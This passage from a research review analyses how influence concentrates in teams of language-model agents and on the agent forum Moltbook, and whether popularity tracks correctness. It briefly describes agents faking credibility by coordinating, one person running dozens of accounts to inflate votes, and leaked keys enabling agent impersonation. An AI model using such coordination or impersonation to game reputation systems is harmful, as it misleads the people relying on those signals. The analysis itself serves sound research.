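The largest cascades also grew with team size N, roughly as N^0.85, so a team 64 times as large had a largest cascade about 34 times the size. The largest merges grew only about sixfold. Much of the growth in the largest cascades comes from larger teams having more tasks and so producing more cascades, since the largest of more draws from a heavy-tailed distribution tends to be larger. For a power law with α = 2.22 and no cutoff, the increase in the number of cascades is enough to make the largest grow as N^0.82.

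### Too little merging

Delegation and contradiction open new lines of work, and merging brings them back together. In the median cascade, 19% of events were merges and 21% were contradictions. In the largest 1% of cascades, 8% were merges and 34% were contradictions. The largest cascades were therefore the most disputed, which is another reason not to treat a cascade's size as a sign that agents endorsed the claim.

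Context limits may contribute to the shortage. Agents had a 4,000-token window and could write up to 1,000 tokens at a time, so a prompt could hold only about four full-length outputs. An agent can contradict an output after seeing only that one, but it needs to see all the branches to merge them well.

Teams did best at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most active runs failed. The failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Harder tasks probably cause both more disputes and more failures, so this comparison can't show that a lack of merging caused the failures.

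To test that, Venkatesh and Cui introduced Deficit-Triggered Integration, which forces a merge when a cascade has branched too much. After t events, the expected pressure from contradictions is a × t^b, with a and b estimated from earlier runs. The deficit is this pressure minus the number of merges so far. The method triggers a merge when the deficit exceeds a threshold, set at one standard deviation above the average deficit at which cascades ended in the earlier runs. It then issues a prompt to combine the latest claims from all active branches and resolve their disagreements. The agents working on that cascade receive the result and continue from it.

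The intervention raised task success in every reported combination of task and structure. The relative gain ranged from 2.07% for question answering on a chain to 12.34% for planning on densely connected networks. For a planning team that started at the average success rate of 45%, the largest gain would be about five and a half percentage points. Large cascades still occurred but were smaller, and the busiest agents did a smaller share of the work.

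The experiment gives better evidence than the comparison between failed and successful runs, because the researchers themselves changed the amount of merging. But each forced merge also adds a model call to resolve disagreements and a summary that every agent receives. A control group with the same extra effort spent on something else would show how much of the gain comes from merging.

### Active or right?

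Claims may attract work because they are already active, or because they are right and agents recognise it. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't measure whether each claim is correct. The logs record each claim's author, time, length, parents, root, depth and status, but the status can only be proposed, revised, contradictory or merged. The only measure of correctness is task success, which applies to a whole run. In the crash example, the run would count as a success even though its whole cascade grew from a false claim.

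The experimental summary lists endorsements among the recorded events, but none of the five measures in the table counts them separately, so the reported data don't isolate approval either.

Venkatesh and Cui take the positive estimates of β as evidence of preferential attachment, the rich-get-richer process. Their account of the routing rule is less definite, attributing renewed attention to both a claim's prominence and its relevance to the task. The prompt also told agents to correct errors and build on useful reasoning, so quality probably had some influence. Position matters too, because every agent in a star network can see the central agent's claims, and those claims would attract more follow-up for that reason alone.

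Across the four models tested, a higher β was associated with higher task success. GPT-4o-mini had a β of 0.16 and succeeded 48% of the time, while Qwen 2.5 7B had a β of 0.07 and succeeded 27% of the time. This doesn't show that reinforcement favours the truth, because a better model may both solve more tasks and sustain longer discussions.

These values of β are also small. At 0.16, a claim with a hundred times as much activity as another is only about twice as likely to be taken up next. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz analysed networks in which each new item links to one earlier item, chosen with probability proportional to its number of links raised to a fixed exponent. The number of links per item follows a power law only when the exponent is exactly 1, and the tail falls off faster when it is smaller. By their formulas, about 1 item in 200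 has at least 20 links when the exponent is 1, compared with about 1 in 60,000 when it is 0.16. The measured preference for active claims is therefore much too weak to produce a power law in this way.

Large cascades can form even when no agent prefers popular claims or true ones. Suppose agents ignore activity, and each new claim starts its own cascade with probability r and otherwise builds on an existing claim picked at random. Because every existing claim is equally likely to be picked, a cascade of fifty claims grows fifty times as fast as a cascade of one. This is the Yule–Simon process, and its cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent 1 + 1/(1−r). If 18% of new claims are roots, the exponent is 2.22, the same as the one fitted for all activity from one root.

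### The same heavy tail from luck or from merit

A heavy tail can arise even when all items are equally good. In Gleeson, Ward and colleagues' *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013), each user's screen shows one meme, and a new post from someone the user follows replaces it. No meme has an advantage, and each gains and loses screens at the same average rate, which corresponds to λ = 1. Luck makes a few of them very popular. The exponent is 1.5, or somewhat higher if a few users have a great many followers, but still below 2. The exponents that Venkatesh and Cui fitted are mostly above 2, so their suggestion that teams operate near λ = 1 doesn't explain those exponents without further assumptions.

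Merit alone can also produce a heavy tail. In *Scale-free Networks without Growth or Preferential Attachment*, Caldarelli, Capocci and colleagues gave every item a fixed fitness and linked two items whenever their combined fitness passed a threshold. Although popularity had no effect on the links and very high fitness was exponentially rare, the number of links per item followed a power law with an exponent of 2. If fitness meant correctness, the claims with the most links would be the most correct.

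If active claims tend to gain more activity, agents may be following popularity, or they may be responding to which claims are right. Suppose half of all claims are right and attract an average of four follow-ups per round, while the other half are wrong and attract an average of one. Agents can't see how many follow-ups a claim has. Claims with no follow-ups in the first round will average about 1.1 in the second, and claims with four will average about 3.8. Past activity predicts future activity because it correlates with being right, even though it doesn't influence the agents. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, found the same pattern in a simulation of 400,000 items whose growth depended only on age and a fixed fitness. Items gained links nearly in proportion to the number they already had, as preferential attachment predicts.

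Pooling different tasks can be similarly misleading. In *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (2026), the rate of spread within each simulated group was proportional to the number already infected, but the rate differed between groups. Pooling the data made spread seem to jump at a threshold, because the groups with many infections were mostly those where infection spread fast. Some tasks likewise generate more follow-up than others, whichever claim agents pick. Venkatesh and Cui estimate β separately by task type and structure, which removes part of this problem, but tasks of the same type still differ.

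Franchini observed that self-copying and a fixed preference can look identical in Pólya's urn. In *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) prove more generally that every model based on fixed, unobserved differences has an equivalent based on reinforcement that generates exactly the same data. In one example, a scientist's constant talent determines the average impact of her papers. In the equivalent reinforcement model, all scientists start out equal, and the expected impact of each new paper depends on the impact of its author's earlier ones. Both models fit the citation records of 2,908 scientists equally well, and no statistical test on those records could favour either.

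### Data that would decide it

Better analysis of the existing logs could narrow the possibilities. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2016), in *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks*, estimate the effects of popularity and fitness together from time-stamped data. They assume that an item's chance of a new link is its fixed fitness multiplied by some function of its current number of links. They found both effects in data on Facebook wall posts, with fitness the stronger. Landry (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, proposes estimating a mixture of response rules instead of assuming that one rule fits everyone.

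Venkatesh and Cui's logs include the times and parent links needed for this kind of analysis. But the result would depend on the assumed form of the model, as the twin theorem implies. Fitness would also include anything lasting that makes a claim attractive, so a false claim with clear wording or a well-connected author could have high fitness.

Correctness labels would be more useful. Someone could check the intermediate claims in a sample of runs, then compare true and false claims that had the same activity at the same step. If the true claims later attracted more revisions and merges, and the false ones more contradictions, the team would be responding to something associated with truth. The labels wouldn't rule out other explanations, such as better-connected agents making more of the true claims.

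Replaying runs would separate the effect of early activity from the effect of correctness. Suppose a true claim and a false one have both appeared by step 5, and neither has had any follow-up. An experimenter could restart the run from that point many times, adding three follow-ups to the true claim in half of the replays and to the false one in the other half. If activity attracts work, later follow-up will favour whichever claim got the early three. If agents respond to correctness, the true claim will do better in both halves. Both effects may well appear in the same experiment.

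The added follow-ups would have to carry as little information as possible. A revision usually contains reasons, so three good revisions add support for a claim as well as activity. Short notes that another agent is working on the claim would raise its activity without adding evidence for it.

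## Whether influence goes to reliable agents

Following popularity does no harm if the most popular agents are also the most accurate. In the agent teams Venkatesh and Cui studied, a few agents did a disproportionate share of the work, but they were not necessarily the reliable ones. Influence might shift toward reliable agents if agents choose their own collaborators and choose well. Otherwise, an operator would need a rule that directs influence to them.

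### Agents that choose their collaborators

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) grew networks with two types of agent, which differed in language model or in the role their prompt assigned. Each agent had one of five passages relevant to a question, which gave it a reason to consult others.

A network starts with two agents of each type and no links, and grows over 100 steps to about 54 agents. At each step, a program arranges three meetings between a sender and a receiver. In half of the steps, a newly joined agent takes part in all three. The sender writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it, and the receiver grants the sender some number of tokens, rounds of conversation and units of reasoning effort, or nothing. The program rescales these grants so that every step adds the same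 total, then adds them to the strength of the link between the two agents.

Popularity matters when the program picks who meets. It picks type R with probability

(L_R + 1.5 N_R) / (L + 1.5 N),

where L_R is the strength of type R's links so far, N_R is the number of R agents, and L and N are the totals for the whole network. It counts outgoing links when picking senders and incoming links when picking receivers, then takes any agent of the chosen type at random. Past links end up with 80% of the weight in this draw and head counts with 20%. The agents therefore didn't create the rich-get-richer dynamics by themselves. The program makes the popular type more visible, and the agents decide how much to grant whoever they meet.

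Let θ be type R's share of everything sent so far, and let the response curve F(θ) be its expected share of the next step's grants. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that θ converges to a single stable equilibrium, where F(θ) = θ, if F always brings two different shares closer together. Their full model tracks six shares, for sending and receiving each of the three resources. With F estimated from a sample of the agents' grants, the model predicted the networks' actual shares with an average error of 10 to 11%.

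Suppose receivers grant R senders twice as much as they grant others. New agents do the sending in a quarter of the steps, and half of them are R whatever has happened before. Ignoring chance within a step,

F(θ) = 0.125 + 0.75 × 2s/(1 + s), with s = 0.1 + 0.8θ,

where s is the chance that the program picks an R sender from the existing agents. R's share settles at 74%, compared with 62.5% if the program had picked both types equally often. It settles there whether R starts with 5% of the links or 95%. Early luck fades in this model, so a type that stays on top does so because receivers keep preferring it, and popularity magnifies that preference.

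Receivers mostly preferred stronger models. Influence here means everything a type sends divided by everything it receives. GPT-4.1 typically gained more influence than GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B. But the prompts named each agent's model and role, so receivers may have responded to the name rather than the quality of the pitch. Repeating the experiment with the names hidden would show which one they responded to.

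An agent's role could affect its influence more than the strength of its model. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Explainers generally gained more influence than Verifiers, Proponents more than Opponents, and Comprehensive Analysts more than Selective Analysts. This usually remained true when Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave the less popular role in each pair the stronger model. They call this a glass-ceiling effect. It is a particular problem for accuracy because Verifiers and Opponents are the agents most likely to look for mistakes.

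A strong model is not always the best source either. In one of the study's example questions, which asks for the name of a place, one of the five passages contains the whole answer, so the agent with that passage is worth listening to whatever model it runs on.

### What central agents spread

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the links and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. The share of agents with correct answers rose and the share with hallucinated answers fell when the central agents were the reliable ones, and the opposite happened when they were not. Hallucinations from central agents spread widely, while those from peripheral agents often did not spread.

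Every agent in this test ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the contrast came from what the central agents passed on rather than from differences in model strength. Their prominence amplified both true and false content.

An operator can reduce the favoured type's advantage by subtracting an amount β from every grant that the other type makes to it, though no grant can fall below zero. This β is unrelated to the feedback strength and majority force also written as β. Raising β improved truthfulness modestly when the favoured agents were less reliable and gradually reduced it when they were more reliable. Dasaratha and He's platform could adjust its weight on popularity by counting agents, but an operator must know which type is reliable to set β well.

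### Settling on one peer too early

Agents with experience of their peers can still favor the less reliable one. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent delegate simple sums to one of two peers for 50 rounds. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%. The prompt gave both peers' records and a reminder that a rarely tried peer may be underexplored. In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to give nearly all the sums to one peer, and in many runs that peer was B.

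An agent can easily get stuck this way. Suppose it tries each peer once and then always picks the one with the better record. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, A gets its first sum wrong and B gets its first one right. A's record is then 0% and B's will always be above that, so the agent never returns to A.

Fifty rounds is not much evidence, though. Even if the agent gave each peer 25 sums, A would come out ahead only about three-quarters of the time. The models mistakenly stopped comparing the peers after far fewer rounds.

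A standard algorithm called upper confidence bound avoids this by adding a bonus to each peer's success rate. After t rounds, a peer that the agent has tried n times gets a bonus of √(ln t / n). At round 50, this is 1.98 for a peer tried once and 0.28 for one tried 49 times, so the agent tries the neglected peer again. In a version where the peers were right 60% and 40% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B ended up favouring the worse peer in 50% of runs, no better than chance. Giving it the formula reduced this to 23%, and giving it the computed scores reduced it to zero.

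The same pattern appeared in groups. In one test, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Choi and colleagues propose a remedy called MACE, which scores each peer on its past performance and on how much its answer differs from others', then adds a bonus for uncertainty. On a set of hard science questions, four different models using MACE averaged 58% correct after three rounds of discussion, compared with 46% when they chose peers unaided and 44% when they chose at random.

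MACE learns from rewards based on the correct answers, which an operator won't have for an open question. But the operator can train it on old questions with known answers, because settings learned on one set of questions also beat the alternatives on another set without further feedback.

### Weighting endorsements by credibility

*Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs no correct answers. In its simulation, 100 language-model agents vote for 30 rounds on how to divide resources between two research topics. The researchers arbitrarily designated one topic as true, and it progresses faster when both get equal resources. At the start, 70 agents favour the false topic. Each round, agents see a signal of recent support for each topic and a noisy measure of its progress, which popularity slightly distorts.

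An agent's vote has weight α × e^(2c), where α is its confidence and c its credibility, which starts at 1. Each topic has a support signal Θ, a running average of the changes in its share of the vote. The rule multiplies these changes by the average credibility of the topic's supporters and subtracts a penalty for rapid growth without credible backing. The credibility of an agent that backs the topic then changes by

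0.1 × (Θ now − Θ before) × e^(−r/2),

where r is the topic's current share of the vote. The last factor favours agents that back a topic early. A good track record here means having backed a topic while its support was accelerating, which is not the same as having been right.

He and colleagues compared the credibility rule with three others. In the first, every vote counts equally and agents see how popular each topic is. The second is staking, where agents gain voting weight when their topic progresses. The third also counts votes equally, but agents see only the noisy progress. Averaged over ten runs, the credibility rule brought most support to the true topic. Support drifted away from it under staking and under voting with visible popularity, while voting without visible popularity improved slowly. The credibility rule also recovered best from a burst of misinformation.

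Staking failed even though it rewards real progress, probably because resources speed up progress in this simulation. Under the published formula, a false topic with 70% of the resources advances by 1.02 per round at the start of its main growth phase, compared with 0.99 for the true topic. Progress therefore partly measures popularity. When He and colleagues based credibility on progress instead of support, their own rule did much worse.

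The truth affects both what agents observe and the starting population, in which ten supporters of the true topic have very firm views and no supporter of the false topic does. Runs with ten equally firm supporters of the false topic would show whether the rule favors true views or firmly held ones.

The published settings also fit the results poorly. A topic's progress changes only at random until it reaches 2.0, and a topic that starts at zero has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of reaching that level in 30 rounds. Yet the chart of the true topic's progress marks later phases. An agent that backs a topic while its support rises from 30% to 100% gains less than 6% in voting weight from credibility, too little to move a population much. Either the runs used other settings or something besides these weights drove the recovery.

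The rule had its largest advantage when evidence was noisy but still informative. Under extreme noise, all four rules fell toward chance. Recovery was also slower and less stable when the topics were closer in quality. Because credibility comes from movements in support, agents can fake it by coordinating. The rule withstood more attackers than staking did, but He and colleagues did not test attackers that earn credibility honestly before abusing it, or that pay others for support.

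### Links toward agents that others rate truthful

In Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models*, a central controller rewires the network using agents' ratings of one another. At any time, an agent is truthful, hallucinating or unsure of the answer. The paper gives three conditions under which a fully truthful population returns to full truthfulness after small lapses:

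- A truthful agent whose neighbours are all truthful stays truthful.
- An agent that is hallucinating or unsure has some chance of becoming truthful when nearly all its neighbours are.
- When few agents are untruthful, few links lead to them.

These conditions aren't quite sufficient, because they don't limit the damage one wrong neighbour can do. Suppose every agent has ten neighbours, one wrong neighbour misleads a truthful agent 20% of the time in each round, and a wrong agent recovers 50% of the time. Each wrong agent then misleads two others per round on average, so errors spread even though all three conditions hold. In this example, errors would die out only if the number of neighbours times the chance of being misled by one of them were smaller than the chance of recovery. Even then, the result covers only small lapses, not a population that starts out mostly wrong.

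In the experiment, 100 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about a document, and 30% of them had a paragraph containing the answer. Every 200 iterations, agents graded their neighbours' answers, and the controller added links to agents with high grades and removed links to agents with low ones. The population settled at about 90% truthful and 10% hallucinating, and reached that split faster than populations on fixed networks built around central agents.

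Truthful answers received an average grade of 6.65, admissions of ignorance 5.50 and hallucinations 4.98. The proof that rewiring favours truthful agents assumes that grades follow this order and that raters make independent errors. If the raters share a misconception about a question, hallucinating agents get the higher grades and the rewiring rule directs links to them, and adding raters makes this outcome more certain.

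Shared errors are a risk because all the raters run on one model. They also grade without looking at their own paragraphs, so they can judge whether an answer looks plausible but have little to check it against. The average grades could hide questions on which the raters preferred the hallucinations. The network is also too small for the guarantee to apply, since it requires about 1,600 raters for each agent if the grades are out of ten.

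### How many agents a population really hears

A population can also ignore most of its reliable agents because everyone listens to the same few. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control how concentrated attention is with a setting called attention width, here written b. Each source has a score s, which combines how much a reader has heard from it with its standing in the network. The reader's weight on a source is s^(1/b), divided by the sum of s^(1/b) over all the reader's sources.

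Suppose a reader has ten sources, and one scores twice as high as each of the others. That source gets 99% of the weight at b = 0.1, 18% at b = 1 and 11% at b = 10. The researchers impose the width through the prompt, which includes only the highest-scoring sources that together hold 90% of the weight. The experiments therefore test the effect of showing agents fewer peers, not how widely a model naturally spreads its attention.

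If a group's estimate gives agent i's original evidence weight qᵢ, the estimate's effective sample size is 1/Σqᵢ². For a hundred equally weighted agents, this is 100. Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of averaging, that if one agent is everyone else's top source and attention is narrow enough, the effective sample size is at most eight, however large the population. As attention narrows further, it approaches two, because nearly all the weight goes to the top agent and the agent it listens to.

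Wide attention gives everyone's evidence equal weight only if links are mutual and all agents have the same number of contacts. In a star network of 100 agents, where 99 are connected only to one central agent, the effective sample size is only about four.

In an experiment with 24 agents that each had a different clue, the researchers put a confidently wrong agent at the hub. Widening attention raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. It raised accuracy by 61 points with 16 agents in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. Without the wrong agent, narrow attention did not cause accuracy to collapse.

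Placing stronger models at the centre of a network can also help. When agents had to coordinate their choices with their neighbours, a network of 50 agents had about 11 fewer conflicts when the stronger models were at the centre than when they were at the edge.

To stop any source from dominating, Liu and colleagues give each one a penalty that lowers its weight and grows when the source attracts more than its share of attention. With narrow attention, this raised accuracy over the discussion from 10% to 61% in the clue task and from 5% to 18% in Werewolf.

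Equal influence is the best policy only if agents are equally accurate. Suppose one agent's estimate has an error variance of 1, nine others have a variance of 9 each, and all the errors are independent. An equally weighted average has a variance of 0.82, which is lower than the best agent's alone. Weighting each agent by the inverse of its variance lowers the variance to 0.50, but that requires knowing how accurate each agent is.

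### A check that popularity cannot supply

All these designs need some information about truth that doesn't come from popularity. MACE uses correct answers, the credibility rule needs agents that can see real differences in progress, and equalising attention needs private evidence that is right more often than not. The rewiring rule needs raters that can recognise a true answer. If raters approve of whatever most agents already believe, a reputation score only measures popularity.

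An operator can check agents' reliability independently by testing them on questions with known answers. About 30 questions per agent are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, an agent that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. If the better agent is right only 60% of the time, about 130 per agent are needed. The scores are useful only if reliability on these questions carries over to the open questions that matter.

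## Votes and followers on Moltbook

Moltbook is an online forum, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, and upvote or downvote one another's posts. It opened in late January 2026 and is the only large public setting outside an experiment where agents see popularity signals. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) explains that the feed can rank posts by score. Votes can therefore bring a post more readers. Each agent also has karma, a running total of the approval its posts and comments have received.

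Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on their owner's computer. About every half hour, it fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), commenting was a step on this checklist in the early weeks, while voting was only a suggestion elsewhere in the instructions. That may be why 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. It may also help explain why upvotes grow more slowly than comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow in proportion. They regard the cause as an open question.

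TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* reports that Meta confirmed that it had bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026. The site is still running, but it is quieter and a few accounts dominate it. De Marzo and colleagues counted about 124,000 active agents a week at the launch peak and less than a tenth of that by October, when agents wrote roughly 10,000 posts a day. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts it sampled from June to September, up from 6% in the launch phase. On 1 October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents and had verified that 214,000 of them belonged to a person.

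### How unequal the votes are

Inequality here is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two accounts drawn at random, divided by twice the mean. Suppose five accounts have 20 upvotes in total, one with 16 and the others with 1 each. Of the 25 possible draws (the same account can come up twice), 8 pair the leader with another account, a gap of 15, and the other 17 have no gap. The average gap is 4.8 and twice the mean is 8, so the Gini is 0.6. It would be 0 if each account had four upvotes. If one account had all 20, it would be 0.8, the maximum for five accounts.

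*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,083 accounts over Moltbook's first 12 days, to 8 February. Upvotes received were far more concentrated among accounts than posts written, with Gini coefficients of 0.992 and 0.601 respectively. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of the upvotes. Upvotes were also concentrated on a minority of posts, with the top tenth receiving 96.64% of the total in an analysis by Wang and colleagues, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

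Some of this voting can't be ordinary. One post in Price and colleagues' data had 886,840 upvotes, but De Marzo and colleagues found only 184,909 agents that posted or commented over eight months. Most of those upvotes must have come from accounts that never posted or commented, or that voted more than once. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.837.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' data cover the same days and another month, yet no post in them has more than 7,858 upvotes, presumably because the platform had removed or corrected the largest counts by then. In their data the top 1% of agents had 43.5% of the upvotes, less than half the earlier share, and the Gini coefficient per agent was between 0.90 and 0.93. Upvotes were still very unequally distributed, but posts that nobody voted on account for part of any such figure. The Gini per post was 0.78, and it would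 have been at least 0.54 even if all the other posts had equal scores, because 53.9% of posts were at zero.

Accounts that posted earlier also tended to be more popular. In Price and colleagues' data, the first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the last quarter averaged 1.9. The gap between the medians was smaller, at 21 and 1. Accounts that arrived on day ten also had only two days to collect votes, and the early ones may have had better operators, help from the platform or less competition. Price and colleagues list these alternatives and don't claim to have shown a rich-get-richer process. The shape of the distribution can't identify the cause either, because luck, merit and copying can all produce heavy tails.

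### Do the same accounts stay on top?

In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found that a small minority of agents had most of the followers, a pattern they describe as a power law. An agent's follower count correlated more strongly with its karma (0.43) than with its number of posts (0.25). They conclude that agents follow peers who have proved reliable.

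In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found no group of accounts that stayed influential. For each day up to 8 February, they mapped who commented on whom and calculated PageRank, a score that rises when an account receives comments from high-scoring accounts. A few accounts stood out each day, but they changed from day to day. The researchers also posted 45 requests for agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid references, which were inconsistent with one another. They infer that the agents have no shared memory of who or what matters. The lack of comments is weak evidence for that, because about 60% of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data also received none.

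Dates could explain part of the disagreement. Ting and colleagues wrote after Meta's purchase and don't say when they collected their data, so a hierarchy may have formed after February. But Price and colleagues found extreme inequality during the same days that the leaders in the other study kept changing.

The difference in measures explains more, because followers, karma and total upvotes accumulate, while a daily network starts from zero each day. If a site has 1,000 accounts and a different one gets all the upvotes each day, then after 12 days twelve accounts hold all the votes and the Gini is 0.988, although no account has led for more than one day. Totals can therefore be highly unequal even when the leader changes every day, so a single snapshot of follower counts can't show whether the leaders are stable.

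The turnover may also simply reflect accounts becoming inactive. In Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes, and fewer than a quarter of accounts were active for a day or more. Inactive accounts soon drop out of a daily ranking, whatever other agents thought of them. Li and colleagues also report that the top accounts' share of PageRank fell sharply after the first few days, but the network grew from only 19 accounts on the first day to over 23,000 a week later. Among 19 accounts, the top ten must hold at least 53% of the total. A better test would check whether the leading accounts that were still active a week later also led in new votes.

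Popularity could reinforce itself if agents that receive votes go on to post more. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that they do, most strongly those with high karma. Their measure is the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, which can be high even if votes don't affect posting. If an agent writes ten posts at a steady pace and the second gets the most votes, perhaps because the site was busiest then, the share is 80%. An agent that posted only once scores zero, so the measure also tends to be higher for agents that post often, which have had more chances to earn karma.

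Li and colleagues looked at content instead, comparing each agent's next ten posts with the best-scoring and worst-scoring of its previous ten. They found no more movement toward the best-scoring posts than when they shuffled the scores. The two results are compatible, since an agent can post more without changing what it writes. But the content test would miss a weak response, because so many posts score at or near zero that an agent's best and worst posts often have nearly the same score.

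### Can karma stand for reliability?

Ting and colleagues treat karma as a record of how reliable and helpful an agent has been, but it is calculated without checking any claims.

Studies disagree on whether karma and followers are linked. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001, while Ting and colleagues found 0.43. One sample covers over 100,000 profiles, most of them barely active, and the other covers the accounts that wrote 3,050 posts. This kind of correlation is also very sensitive to extreme values, so a few accounts with very high karma and few followers could bring it close to zero. Ranking the accounts on each measure and correlating the ranks would be a fairer comparison.

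Those extreme karma values look odd. The account with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had about 235,000 but had written only four posts. No post had more than 7,858 upvotes, so the four posts can explain at most about 31,000 of that karma, and comments rarely attract votes. The researchers conclude that such karma came from outside normal participation, though votes on posts that were later deleted might also explain it. Feng and colleagues found a karma value of 14.6 million, more than three times all the upvotes on posts and comments in the larger dataset.

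Zerhoudi and colleagues come closest to comparing votes with quality. Upvotes had almost no correlation with a post's length (0.06) or with whether it contained a link (0.02), and a modest one with its number of comments (0.32). From this they conclude that votes do not indicate quality. But length and links are poor measures of quality, since a short post can be accurate. Longer posts were more likely to get a reaction, with 85% of posts over 500 words receiving a comment or vote, compared with 17% of posts of up to ten words.

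### Human direction

People can also tell their agents what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate such posts from autonomous ones by their timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and a person's prompts should make the intervals less even. Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18. Three gaps of six minutes and one of 15.7 hours have the same mean but give 1.69. Li classifies accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

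By this standard, 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. These are shares of accounts, not of posts or votes, and they cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The method therefore positively identified 1,510 autonomous accounts, or 2.7% of the 55,932 in the data. None of six viral themes, which included claims of consciousness and a crustacean religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

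Irregular timing is doubtful evidence that a person is controlling an account. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest long-lived accounts and found that 99 were irregular when posts and comments were counted together. But these accounts typically acted every few minutes or faster, in bursts that suggest scripts. Regular timing doesn't show that an agent is acting independently either, because a person can schedule a program to promote a product every four hours.

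The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, and takes this as confirmation that people came back first. Elsewhere it explains a high share of regular accounts in the first days after the restart differently, saying that scheduled agents came back before people because they needed no reconnection. Both patterns could occur at different times, but the explanations contradict each other.

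The shutdown happened because a configuration error had left the site's database open, exposing 1.5 million of the keys that let a program act as a particular agent. TechRadar reports that anyone could take a key and impersonate its agent. The name on a post from those first days therefore doesn't establish which agent wrote it, and both Price and colleagues' data and the daily PageRank networks cover those days. The security company Wiz also found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered at the time, an average of 88 each. A person with 88 accounts could add 88 upvotes to a single post.

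Comments are also an unreliable measure of attention. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in its main comment sample, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

The platform's own accounts can also distort vote totals. Price and colleagues refer to the most upvoted "non-system" agent, which implies that system accounts were among the leaders, but they describe removing only accounts with missing names from the Gini calculation. The 16 posts from those accounts had over two million upvotes. Test accounts would distort the totals in the same way, and these studies don't isolate them.

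### Checking votes against accuracy

None of these studies measured whether accurate posts get more votes than inaccurate ones. Measuring this would require checkable claims, timestamped votes, and comparisons between posts with equal early exposure.

Checkable claims are easier to find now than at launch. Exame found that engineering posts had risen from 15.7% to 27.6% of its sample. It also found that one of September's most upvoted titles was about tool calls that stay in a queue after losing their authorisation. A researcher could test many such claims by running the software, and should label them true or false without seeing the votes.

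Vote timing and exposure are harder to measure. The public interface that Price and colleagues used gives vote totals but not who voted. The dataset in *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) can store time-stamped votes and includes repeated snapshots of which posts the feeds displayed. However, linking each post and comment to an author would take 158,965 of its 162,024 time-stamped links, leaving only about 3,000 for votes, replies and feed appearances combined.

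The snapshots would still help researchers match similar posts. Mukherjee and colleagues used them to compare posts on which several agents had acted almost simultaneously with similar posts where this had not happened. Posts with these bursts of activity had about six times as many early interactions and appeared in feeds over three times as much. The difference in interactions is partly automatic, since the comments or votes in a burst count as early interactions. The difference in feed appearances may arise because appealing posts attract bursts and also stay visible, and the researchers present it only as an association.

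A test of accuracy should pair a true post with a false one from the same submolt and hour, with similar feed positions and the same number of upvotes after, say, the first hour. Later votes would then show whether agents favour the true post. Pairing posts by the same author would also hold karma and followers fixed, which is feasible now that one account wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 posts Exame sampled from June to September. Votes from accounts with the same owner should count as one, and both posts should date from a period with the same checklist, because a new instruction to vote could change what a vote means.

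Such a study would need about 1,600 true posts and 1,600 false ones, treated as independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 51% of the true posts and 46% of the false ones receive a later upvote. Even then, true posts might also be better written, and equal exposure wouldn't remove that difference. Assigning early votes at random would isolate the effect of popularity, but not the effect of truth.

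## Experimental controls that separate popularity from truth

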